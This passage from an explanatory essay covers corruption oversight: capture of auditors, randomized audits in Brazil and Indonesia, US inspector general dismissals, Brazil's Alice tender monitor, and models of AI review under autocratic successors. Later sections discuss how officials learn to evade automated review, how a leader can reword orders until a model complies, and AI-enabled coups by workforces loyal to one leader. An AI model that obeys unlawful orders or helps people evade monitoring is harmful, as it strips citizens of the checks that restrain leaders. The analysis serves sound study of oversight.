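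The principal can also make D smaller, the remedy Laffont and Tirole emphasise. Their regulated firm makes extra profit when Congress doesn't know how low its costs could be. Congress can reduce this profit by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. The firm then has less to gain from the agency's silence, but it also becomes less efficient. Similarly, if a formula decides who wins public contracts, a minister has fewer favours to sell but also less room to use good judgement. Tirole suggests that the danger of such deals helps explain why organisations rely so much on impersonal rules, and the effects of all these precautions may matter more than the bribes that come to light.

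In Laffont and Tirole's model, rival interests can push a regulatory agency in the same direction. Local residents who dislike a factory's pollution want it to produce less. Congress accepts lower output when it knows little about the factory's costs, so both the residents and the firm may gain if the agency hides what it knows.

Overseers are probably harder to corrupt than the model implies. Some auditors would refuse any bribe, and an appointing authority can look for them, but it cannot identify them reliably. Keeping an auditor honest also costs the most in the offices where misjudging an auditor's character would do the most harm.

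### Several overseers and one appointing authority

Several overseers should be harder to capture than one. Suppose a leader has a 20 percent chance of capturing any particular overseer. If there are three of them, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture the others, the chance of capturing all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that one authority appoints all three, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the leader captures this authority and, through it, all the overseers. The chance that all three are captured becomes

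0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 percent.

Suppose three overseers each have a 20 percent chance of being captured, independently of one another. The chance that all three are captured is 0.8 percent. If the same authority appoints all three, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone captures that authority and, through it, all the overseers, the total rises to 10.7 percent, about thirteen times as high. Adding a fourth overseer would reduce it only to 10.1 percent, whereas halving the chance of capturing the appointing authority would reduce it to 5.8 percent. Poland had many courts, but politicians who controlled the council that selected judges could influence all of them. Overseers can share other weaknesses, such as relying on a single source of money or documents.

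The calculation assumes that a single honest overseer can expose the leader without the others' agreement. If the three form a committee that publishes only what a majority approves, the leader needs to capture just two of them. The chance of that is 10.4 percent even when the three are independent. But letting each overseer act alone makes false accusations more likely. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest official, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. One option is to let each overseer publish evidence alone but require wider agreement for punishment.

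### Audits in Brazil and Indonesia

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. Mayors could not predict an inspection or arrange to avoid it. The auditors worked for the federal government, so mayors had no power over their careers. The government published the auditors' findings and passed them to prosecutors.

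Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. They compared municipalities audited before the election with those audited after it. The lottery set the order, so the two groups should have been similar. The later audits showed how corrupt the mayors in the second group had been, but too late to affect the vote. Where auditors found two cases of corruption, publishing them before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or 17 percent. The effect was about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news, and there an audit before the election helped honest mayors.

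Because the lottery sometimes drew the same municipality twice, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could measure the effect of audits on corruption itself. Auditors found 8 percent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. An earlier audit also made legal action against corruption 20 percent more likely. The paper estimates that most of the reduction came from fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties, which suggests that working courts mattered more than attentive voters.

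An 8 percent reduction is modest. It may understate the programme's effect, because every mayor in the comparison knew that the lottery might draw his town, and this alone may have discouraged theft. It would overstate the effect if mayors who had already been audited had learned to hide theft better.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested patrols and alarms in the same experiment, in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned before work began that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. In others, organisers invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending, and in some of these they also handed out anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour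 should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent.

The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending by about 8 percentage points, though roughly a fifth of the money still disappeared. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which an auditor of receipts is unlikely to catch. The invitations had little effect on average. They reduced theft from wages, which villagers would have received themselves, but not from materials, where the loss to each villager was small. The comment forms helped when schools distributed them but had no clear effect when neighbourhood officials did, perhaps because those officials could influence who received them.

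In both countries, outside auditors deterred some theft. Neither study tested what happens when the person under investigation can dismiss the auditor, which is the usual danger with national leaders.

### The dismissal of the US inspectors general

The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes the US inspectors general as federal agencies' internal audit officers. They conduct routine audits and receive reports of problems through hotlines. At the largest agencies, the president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. The law requires him to notify Congress 30 days before dismissing one and, since 2022, to give detailed reasons specific to each case.

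On the night of 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in emails that cited "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. In 1981, Ronald Reagan also dismissed inspectors general, removing all those he had inherited, although he rehired several after Congress objected. A new president may reasonably want different people in these posts, but replacing them lets him choose who will investigate his own administration.

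Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give Congress the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule gives Congress a month to object, but the president can still dismiss the inspector general when the month ends. Congress would now struggle to add stronger protection, since *Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss most senior executive officers at will.

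The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development was not among those dismissed in January. On 10 February his office warned that the administration's staff cuts and funding freeze had weakened controls on $8.2 billion of humanitarian aid. The White House dismissed him the next day. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. The dismissals alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which would require showing that the remaining or newly appointed inspectors general investigate less than they otherwise would. Still, every inspector general now has good reason to think that a critical report could get them dismissed.

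### Making overseers harder to capture

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the official appoint and dismiss the overseer. In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term. The prime minister can propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of a parliamentary committee, who by convention belongs to the opposition. Only a vote of both houses can remove the head. These protections would be weaker if one party controlled both houses and ignored the convention.

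Experimental evidence suggests that it matters who employs an overseer. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, a conflict of interest that also arises when AI companies hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an arrangement that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and randomly checked their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment introduced several changes together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

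An overseer whom nobody can dismiss may still lose its funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports the US inspectors general, and the website where many of them publish their reports went offline. The budget office later released part of the money. A budget fixed for several years, or one set by a legislature, makes such pressure harder to apply, but it also makes it harder to cut the funding of an overseer who wastes it.

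Rotating overseers makes it harder for them to strike deals that depend on trust. An official can't put a promise of future favours in writing, so the overseer has to trust him to keep it, which Tirole argues is easier in a long relationship. Tirole gives the example of French civil servants who move between organisations and so depend less on any one of them. But an auditor who moves every two years may leave just as he begins to understand the accounts. Rotation also doesn't protect an auditor from threats by a leader who controls every post the auditor might move to.

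Whistleblowers are useful sentinels because they often have documents that others can check. Their rewards can also rise with the sum at stake, as the three-level model requires. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money it recovers. If k is 0.15 or less, even a 15 percent reward exceeds the best possible bribe, provided that the government recovers everything the fraudster stood to gain. Such rewards don't work for abuses that leave no money to recover, such as an unlawful order to troops. Whistleblowers also need someone safe to tell. In 2020 Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. A leader who controls the office that receives complaints can silence many sentinels at once by capturing it.

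Requiring overseers to publish what they find stops corrupt ones from selling the power to keep evidence hidden, and it lets journalists and rival overseers check their work. The duty needs exceptions for secret intelligence and for unproven allegations against named people, and a leader will try to stretch these. Overseers can also evade the duty by not looking where they might find something. Publication therefore works better when overseers don't choose what to examine, as in Brazil, where a lottery decided which towns the auditors visited.

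## Using AI to monitor officials

A lottery keeps officials guessing, but auditors can visit only the few towns it draws. Software can check every record it receives. An automated monitor usually works in four steps:

1. It collects records such as tender notices, contracts, budgets and company registers.
2. Fixed rules or a statistical model score each contract or decision by how closely it resembles known misconduct.
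3. A threshold turns the scores into a list of suspicious cases.
4. Human investigators examine those cases and decide whether anything is wrong.

The threshold for flagging a contract matters as much as the model. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 contracts are rigged. With a low threshold, the software might flag 70 percent of the rigged contracts and 10 percent of the honest ones. Investigators would then get 1,120 files, of which 140 are rigged. With a higher threshold, it might flag 40 percent of the rigged contracts and 2 percent of the honest ones. Investigators would then get 276 files, of which 80 are rigged. The shorter list misses 60 more rigged contracts, but a small office might be able to review all of it.

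### Alice, a monitor of Brazilian tenders

Two Brazilian bodies use a monitor called Alice, a Portuguese abbreviation for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". The Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal executive's internal auditor, built it in 2014. In 2016 the CGU gave it to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the external audit court, which has developed its own version.

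Alice began as a list of 21 ways tender notices commonly restricted competition (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022, *Alice*). The software searched for these so that auditors did not have to read every notice in full. The CGU's version now applies 37 tests to about 500 tenders a day (Borges, Belga and colleagues, *ALICE*). Some tests look for suspicious wording, such as specifications so detailed that they favour one supplier. Others check bidders against 46 government databases, including registers of firms barred from public contracts, or compare prices with past purchases. Many of these tests are fixed rules, so much of the system is AI only in a loose sense, though machine learning helps to classify purchases and estimate normal prices.

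Alice emails its results every day to auditors and to the bodies making the purchases. For the riskiest cases it also opens an audit task, and an auditor confirms or rejects the alert. This can take as little as eight days, often soon enough to correct a tender before bidding. Borges and colleagues contrast this with an average of 400 days for a conventional audit, though that usually covers much more than one tender.

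The best evidence on false alarms comes from *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, in which two CGU auditors, Dantas and Martins, examined 17 alerts about three state-owned technology and telecommunications firms in 2021. Thirteen of the alerts, or 76 percent, were false. The sample was small and not random, it included one tender twice, and auditors were still examining one of the four alerts counted as valid. The rate may be lower elsewhere, because state-owned firms follow a separate procurement law that the tests did not fit well. Borges and colleagues report that switching off weak tests has since reduced false alarms, but they give no figure.

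A monitor can be worth having even if it is wrong three times out of four. Changing three of the tenders produced a recorded benefit of R$18.4 million, which Dantas and Martins equate to about 60 years of one auditor's salary.

The larger sums that Brazilian agencies report are harder to interpret. Between 2019 and June 2022, the CGU counted R$9.7 billion in tenders suspended or cancelled after alerts. A suspended tender may go ahead later at a similar price, so the total doesn't measure savings. OECD's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser* puts the financial benefit at R$1.3 billion, using the CGU's own method. For the audit court, Rocha and colleagues cite a benefit of R$3.8 billion in 2019 alone, but Menezes (2022) found that the court had prevented about R$291 million of undue spending from 2017 to 2020. The definitions of "benefit" presumably differ. None of these figures comes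 from comparing tenders that Alice checked with similar ones it did not, so they can't show how much auditors would have caught without it.

More recent evaluations mostly measure speed. *ALICE 360 V2.0 AI in Procurement Oversight* (2025), a presentation by Brazil's audit court, describes a pilot of a newer version in six state or municipal courts and two of the audit court's own departments. In one department, auditors completed four investigations in three hours, up from one in the same time before the pilot. That is a large gain if the investigations were as thorough as before, but the figure doesn't measure thoroughness.

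### Predicting corruption from town budgets

Alice checks individual purchases. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, tried to use budgets alone to predict which Brazilian municipalities were corrupt. They used 797 budget items and the findings of the CGU's lottery audits to train a model that combines many small decision trees, then tested it on other cases.

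The model classified 72 percent of cases correctly. Auditors had found corruption in about 42 percent of cases, so always answering "not corrupt" would have been right 58 percent of the time. The model's AUC was 0.77, which means it ranks a randomly chosen corrupt municipality as riskier than a randomly chosen clean one 77 percent of the time. These results are useful for deciding where to send auditors, but far too weak to justify punishing anyone.

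In a simulation, auditing the municipalities with the highest predicted risk found 84 percent more corrupt ones than the same number of lottery audits. If 42 percent of municipalities are corrupt, 100 lottery audits would find about 42 corrupt ones and 100 targeted audits about 77, with the other 23 or so being false alarms. The journal version, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), also reports almost twice as many detections. But the simulation leaves out how mayors might react to the new policy, for instance by changing how they keep their accounts.

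### Missing records, unreliable labels and ignored alerts

A monitor can only check the records it gets. Brazilian law lets state-owned firms keep a contract's estimated value secret, so Alice often has no value to check. Ash and colleagues replaced each missing budget figure with the average for that item, which was reasonable for research. In a working monitor, the same method would make a town that withheld a suspicious figure look normal.

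A model also needs past cases that someone has already labeled corrupt or clean. If these labels come from ordinary prosecutions, the model learns whom prosecutors chose to pursue. In a country that had mostly investigated small-town mayors, it would mostly learn to flag small-town mayors. Ash and colleagues largely avoid this problem because a lottery chose which towns were audited. A government that replaced the lottery with their model would lose this source of unbiased labels, which is a good reason to keep some audits random.

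Researchers can interpret even good audits differently. Ash and colleagues mainly used one research team's labels, derived from the audit reports, which marked 42 percent of cases as corrupt. Another team's labels, for a somewhat different set of cases, marked only 24 percent. Muço (2025), in *Measuring Corruption from Text Data*, built an automated index of the irregularities in such reports. It explains 71 to 73 percent of the variation in human coders' counts, in samples where the coders largely agreed. The index makes labelling cheaper and more consistent, but it cannot recover what the auditors missed. Few countries have audit records this good. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a study from Ecuador, attributes the limited research on machine learning for detecting corruption to the shortage of large, reliable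 labelled datasets.

Leaders can also use AI monitoring against political opponents. The model that Ash and colleagues trained had no information about parties, yet it would have selected some parties' mayors for audit much more often than others. When they adjusted it to select each party's mayors at the same rate, they found similar gains. But a leader who controls the investigators can still have them pursue only the alerts about opponents. Every resulting case might be genuine, which makes the bias hard to prove unless someone outside the government can see which alerts the investigators ignored.

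Sometimes nobody acts on the alerts. By 2018 Alice had fallen into disuse at the CGU. Rocha and colleagues report that the technology worked, but each department could decide whether to use it and no procedure required anyone to deal with its alerts. The CGU then redesigned the process and made examining the most critical alerts mandatory. Even so, in 2021 Alice checked 35,461 purchases within the CGU's remit and produced 4,528 alerts, but auditors recorded an analysis of only 646. They may have settled some of the others informally.

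Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a monitor helps. Suppose Alice flags 40 percent of rigged purchases and auditors pick alerts at random. A rigged purchase then has a 5.7 percent chance of being audited. If the auditors had instead picked 646 purchases at random, the chance would have been 1.8 percent. In this example, the software makes each auditor about three times as effective, but a corrupt official would still usually escape detection.

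### Inheriting a system of automated review

Alice helps auditors check other people's decisions. Governments can also use AI to check their own decisions before they take effect, for example by testing whether a proposed penalty or licence refusal complies with the rules. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) uses a formal model to study what happens when a government builds such a system in good faith and then loses power to someone who wants to abuse it.

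The model has three stages. First, statutes, budgets and staffing determine the safeguards, which change slowly. A government that wants cheaper and faster administration then chooses how many decisions to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review. It weighs the benefits against the running costs and the risk to democracy. Finally, a successor inherits the system, and there is some probability that this successor is an autocrat.

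Peterson divides government actions into those the law clearly permits, those it clearly forbids and those that are contested. The review system reduces these three groups to two results, either letting an action go ahead or flagging it for delay, revision or blocking. Passing review is an administrative result, not a court's ruling that the action is lawful. Peterson calls the line between the two results the "alignment surface", but "review boundary" is a plainer name.

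An autocrat can damage democracy by doing something clearly forbidden and getting away with it, or by finding contested actions that pass review but weaken the courts, the opposition or other limits on his power. Standardised review makes the first kind of abuse easier to detect. But it also decides the same kind of case the same way every time, so people inside the government can learn which actions will pass.

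In the simplest version of the model, the chance that covert abuse succeeds is

1 − e^−(a + w × x × s).

In this formula, x is the share of official decisions that go through the system, and s is how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. The number a stands for weaknesses that would exist without the system, and w is larger when safeguards are weaker. x and s are multiplied because a larger system gives an autocrat more chances, and standardised review lets him use what he learns in one office in the next.

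Anyone using the model must choose how much risk to tolerate. If the limit is 20 percent, a + w × x × s must stay below 0.22. Suppose a is 0.05 and w is 0.5. If review is half-standardised (s = 0.5), a government can put up to 69 percent of its decisions through the system. If s rises to 0.9, it can put through only 38 percent. Safeguards that halve w would raise this to 77 percent.

In this formula, the risk rises smoothly as such systems spread, although Peterson writes that it rises sharply. The user of the model chooses the threshold. Another version of the model, in which an autocrat needs several successful moves instead of one, produces something closer to a tipping point.

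### How more standardisation can raise the risk

Standardisation reduces overt abuse but makes covert abuse easier, so its overall effect depends on which change is larger. Peterson assumes that the first steps deter the most overt abuse, because basic records already expose the most blatant violations. Each further step deters less overt abuse but still makes covert abuse easier.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that an autocrat is in power, that 80 percent of decisions go through the system, and that w is 0.5 and a is zero. Without standardisation, overt abuse succeeds 60 percent of the time.

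| Standardisation (s) | Overt abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 10% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 26% | 28% |
| 1 | 1% | 33% | 34% |

The total risk is lowest when the review is about half standardised. Beyond that point, overt abuse is rare, and further standardisation mainly helps the autocrat learn the boundary. Even so, full standardisation is much safer here than none. Safeguards matter more than finding the exact level of standardisation that minimises risk. If they cut w to a quarter, the total risk under full standardisation falls from 34 to 11 percent.

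Peterson then separates two things that this calculation combines. Auditability means keeping records that let overseers trace and challenge a decision, and in the model more of it always reduces the risk. Standardisation, in the narrower sense of making the boundary stable and uniform, always increases the risk. Reforms often increase both because the same rules, logs and tests produce both, so a reform that improves oversight can still increase a country's risk.

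Governments cannot easily monitor more cases with AI without making the boundary more uniform, because they have too few human reviewers. An AI system usually produces a score rather than a yes or no, so an agency can send uncertain cases to a person. Suppose it has 100,000 cases a year and enough staff to review 10,000. If one case in five is uncertain, the agency can put only half its cases through the system. To include the rest, it has to either hire more reviewers or make the boundary more uniform by letting the software settle more of the uncertain cases.

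In the model, the danger may also outlast its cause. A budget crisis can push a government to expand AI review faster than it can build safeguards, which may need new laws and independent staff. When the crisis ends, a democratic government may find it worthwhile to undo some of the standardisation, but this costs more the larger the system has become. The government may therefore stop before the risk is back below the tolerable level.

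### How far to trust the model

Peterson's paper is theoretical and includes no empirical test. Peterson predicts, for example, that after a change of government, contested actions will pass review more often where automated review is broad and standardised. Nobody yet knows how large w is in a real agency, or whether total risk starts to rise at a level of standardisation that governments will reach.

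The main result also follows closely from Peterson's assumptions that a stable boundary is easier to exploit and that the deterrent effect fades as standardisation increases. The most serious objection is that clearer rules may also settle contested questions, leaving an autocrat fewer actions to exploit. Peterson accepts this and shows that the reversal can disappear if the contested area shrinks fast enough. Which effect is stronger probably varies between areas of law. For example, rules can make a pension calculation almost completely clear, but probably not the question of when a protest threatens public order.

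Some assumptions may also make the danger look smaller than it is. One is that the government adopting the system is public-spirited and takes the risk of an autocratic successor into account. A government that expected to benefit from a weak system would have less reason to build safeguards. Another assumption, in the simple version, is that weaknesses in different offices are unrelated, although agencies often share software.

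Peterson advises limiting how many proposals political leaders can put through the system, keeping the people who evaluate decisions separate from those who carry them out, and making sure that courts or other bodies can reverse an abuse quickly. These safeguards would also help against human officials, but they matter more as the system grows. Peterson does not recommend giving up automated review or record-keeping.

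### Weighing the case for automated monitoring

Automated monitoring can cover 500 tenders a day for little extra cost. No realistic number of auditors could read that many, and the CGU lost 28 percent of its staff between 2012 and 2020. Family ties and job offers from contractors also can't sway software, so an official who wants to suppress an alert has to influence the people who choose the tests or investigate the results. There are fewer of these people to protect, but capturing them could disable the monitor everywhere at once, much as capturing one appointing authority can compromise several overseers.

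Peterson's warning applies only weakly to a tool like Alice. Peterson's model predicts the most danger when AI review is built into important decisions and insiders can learn quickly from its results, and less when AI only advises. Alice cannot approve or block a purchase, and auditors must confirm its alerts. Albania's government, by contrast, has said it wants an AI system to award public contracts.

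That difference could narrow. Borges and colleagues describe plans to show alerts to officials in the government's purchasing system while they are still drafting a tender. Honest officials could then correct mistakes before they cost money, which is probably most of the benefit of the alerts. But dishonest officials would get the same feedback and could use it to learn how to avoid alerts. Dantas and Martins mention that the CGU keeps the details of its tests secret because publishing them could help people evade detection. One compromise would be to show buyers only the alerts about common drafting errors and reserve the fraud tests for auditors. The CGU could also continue some random human audits, which officials cannot learn to avoid.

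Alice also leaves out some of the most powerful people. The presidency and the defence and foreign ministries have their own internal control units and fall outside the CGU's remit. The audit court can examine them, but its tool analyses purchases. It might flag a minister's department for paying too much for laptops, but it does not check for unlawful orders.

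## When AI replaces the officials a leader depends on

Unlawful orders usually come to light because somebody who receives one refuses or reports it. If AI systems did the work of those who receive orders, leaders would depend on far fewer people. Political scientists have a theory of how leaders behave when they need only a few supporters.

### The winning coalition

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explain much of what leaders do by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is about half of it, or less under some voting systems. A military ruler's coalition may be a few dozen officers.

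Leaders can keep their coalition happy with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, or with private rewards that go only to coalition members. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, and spending it on clinics would be worth $2,000 to each citizen. If he shared the money among a coalition of a million people instead, each would get only $1,000, so they would prefer the clinics. In a coalition of a thousand, each member would get $1 million, so they would prefer the money and the clinics would not be built. The clinics are worth more to members than the money only if the coalition has more than 500,000 people.

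Loyalty also depends on the coalition's share of the selectorate, because a member who deserts to a challenger may not get a place in the new coalition. If the coalition has 1,000 members and 100,000 people are eligible to join it, a deserter's chance is about 1 percent, whereas in a two-party democracy it is closer to 50 percent. When the chance is that low, members stay loyal even if the leader pays them little, so he can keep more for himself.

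A dictator whose drones and tax software did the work of soldiers and officials might need the support of only the few people who control those systems. On this theory, he would spend less on the public and be harder to overthrow. In a democracy, a president who replaced half the civil service with software would still need as many votes as before, so his coalition would shrink only if an obedient administration helped him rig or ignore elections.

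The evidence for the theory is also disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the statistical results do not hold up once researchers control properly for how democratic a country is.

### How many people can refuse

Officials can restrain a leader without belonging to his coalition, because they can obstruct an order even if he could survive without their support. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through n officials, and any one of them can stop it by refusing or reporting it. If each does so with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the order gets through is

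(1 − q)^n.

If each official has a 10 percent chance of refusing (q = 0.1), the order gets past 20 officials 12 percent of the time and past 3 officials 73 percent of the time. Most of these officials would obey, so the protection comes almost entirely from how many of them there are.

But officials rarely decide independently, because they read the same news, fear the same boss and watch their colleagues. In every row of this table, each official still refuses 10 percent of the time on average.

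| How the officials behave | Order passes 20 officials | Order passes 3 officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each decides independently | 12% | 73% |
| Half the time nobody dares to refuse; otherwise each refuses with probability 0.2 | 51% | 76% |
| Either all refuse or none do | 90% | 90% |

Copies of one AI model are close to the last row because they share the same training and tend to respond alike to the same request. Twenty copies then restrain a leader no more than one official would. To match 20 independent people, the model would have to refuse 88 percent of unlawful orders.

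A developer might well train a model to refuse some orders, but a leader can reword an order in private until the model accepts it. If each new wording had an independent 12 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is 72 percent. A leader who tried to persuade ten human officials instead would leave ten potential witnesses.

The formula exaggerates the protection people give, because a leader can often go around someone who refuses, or choose more obedient people. If he fills all 20 posts with loyalists who each refuse only 2 percent of the time, the order passes 67 percent of the time without AI.

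### A workforce loyal to one leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this concern to much more advanced AI in *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025). If AI could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and most other workers, a leader could in principle have a workforce that obeyed him alone. Strikes and civil disobedience would put much less pressure on him, because he could replace anyone who refused to work. He might need human allies to take power, but he could replace them afterwards. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, the winning coalition could shrink to almost nobody.

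They do not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, since there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law, but they give several reasons why that pressure may fail. Leaders with no plans to seize power still have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and they already have the authority to ask for them. A president who lawfully commands the armed forces, for example, can reasonably ask that military systems obey him. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when an order might be illegal, or when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war or an epidemic, few people will insist on careful testing.

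In one invented scenario, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead and the courts let him.

The argument depends on two large assumptions. The first is that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration, and will control robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when this will happen, but write that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. The second assumption is that governments and armies will widely use such systems. The argument applies even if no single company leads the field or the country isn't a democracy. It concerns AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. Davidson,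 Finnveden and Hadshar discuss secret loyalties and exclusive access to the most capable AI separately.

Their proposed safeguards mostly try to recreate the restraint that a human workforce provides:

- AI systems should follow the law, and government systems should not serve partisan interests.
- No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should buy from several independent developers.
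- Developers should let outside experts test whether systems obey these rules, and should show legislators from all major parties how they have told the systems to behave.
- Systems should alert independent overseers when someone asks for help with a coup.

A leader who wants to seize power will try to remove these safeguards, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that many would-be autocrats are opportunists who act only if they see an easy chance. The three writers are very unsure which rules would work best. Strict rules could also make the systems less useful, and leaders could then more easily justify dropping those rules.

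### Five mechanisms of presidential power

Rozenshtein assumes much less. He argued in October 2025 that existing AI, or AI available within a few years, could greatly strengthen US presidents under current constitutional law, and he describes five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What limits presidents now | What AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency powers | Emergencies are rare and eventually end | A constant threat of AI-assisted attacks could justify permanent emergency measures |
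| Perfect enforcement | Agencies cannot pursue every violation | Software could detect every violation and start proceedings |
| Information dominance | Government messages take staff, time and money | The government could send every citizen personalised messages at almost no cost |
| National security "black box" | Congress and the courts can ask for explanations | Secret systems that nobody can fully explain could act before anyone asks |
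| Unitary executive | One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees | Software could apply the president's preferences to decisions everywhere |

The first four mechanisms increase what a president can do. Perfect enforcement, for example, could make the law harsher without new legislation, because Congress set many penalties assuming that officials would ignore minor violations.

The fifth mechanism gives the president more control over how officials use all these powers. Rozenshtein imagines a model that learns a president's preferences from speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check every memo and recommendation against those preferences. He thinks presidents now have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leave the rest to officials. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label, and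 the president would occasionally check a few of its answers.

This would reduce the president's problem of hidden action. Even after *Slaughter*, he can dismiss a disobedient official only if he hears about the disobedience, and software that reads every memo could find it. Rozenshtein cites an early example from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group set up by the Trump administration, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them paid resignation. DOGE later used AI to judge from employees' weekly reports whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could look for signs of disloyalty.

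Supporters of presidential control, who want officials to answer to the one person all voters elect, might welcome such a system. Rozenshtein points out that, on their view, a model that aligned millions of decisions with the president's wishes would be the height of democratic accountability. He considers that conclusion absurd and takes it as a reason to doubt their view.

There is also the practical objection that a model's answer about a wetlands permit is only a guess at what the president would decide, and whoever adjusts the model can pass off their own preferences as his. If staff steer 1 percent of its answers, a president who checks 20 at random has only an 18 percent chance of seeing even one of them. The system might therefore move power from career officials to a few technicians and aides, who are also unelected.

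### What US agencies report

The US government publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 inventory, published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in pilot or full operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which uses a higher figure for 2024, puts it at 69 percent. Some of this growth reflects better reporting. NASA's total rose about 2,260 percent to 425 uses, according to FedScoop.

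The AI uses in the federal inventory are a long way from a workforce that could replace the civil service, and most have little to do with obeying or refusing orders. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which regroups the government's data, lists science as the largest topic with 758 uses, followed by administration and IT. Law enforcement has 285. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development were still in pilot or earlier.

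Agencies labelled 445 uses of AI "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risks, such as testing or ways to appeal. The previous administration's definition was wider and included AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Under the narrower definition, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. The narrower definition may miss cases where an official formally makes the decision but almost always accepts the software's suggestion.

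The inventory also omits the places where a loyal AI workforce would be most dangerous. The White House budget office (OMB) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Brookings notes that the inventory also doesn't cover AI used through DOGE. The figures therefore can't establish whether presidents are using AI to replace officials who might refuse their orders.

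### Reasons for doubt

This resistance also blocks lawful policies. If each of 20 officials has a 5 percent chance of stopping a policy because they dislike it or fear extra work, it gets through 36 percent of the time. Rozenshtein asks whether bureaucratic friction might be "a feature, not a bug". How much of it is useful depends on how well officials distinguish unlawful orders from lawful ones they dislike. An AI system that made this distinction better than officials do could block more abuses and fewer legitimate policies.

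Courts and legislatures would also remain. A judge can declare an automated programme illegal even if no official refused to run it, and Congress can refuse to pay for it. But courts usually act after the event and rely on the executive to obey them. In South Korea, the legislature had time to vote against martial law partly because soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders, and it might not have had that time if machines had carried them out instead.

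AI could also help these institutions by letting a committee with a small staff search millions of documents. Instructions to software can leave more complete records than spoken conversations, which helps oversight if someone outside the executive is allowed to read them. Rozenshtein suggests giving Congress more technical experts and creating an inspector general for AI. He acknowledges that presidents can veto limits on their own power, classification can hide systems from scrutiny, and inspectors general can be captured.

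The assumption that AI is capable enough is hard to judge from current use. Brookings attributes slow adoption partly to a shortage of technical staff, cautious managers and awkward purchasing rules. None of these shows that AI cannot do the work. More capable systems would not automatically remove these obstacles, but a determined president might. The danger also begins before the last official leaves. In the refusal example, an unlawful order's chance of passing rises from 12 to 35 percent when the number of officials falls from 20 to 10.

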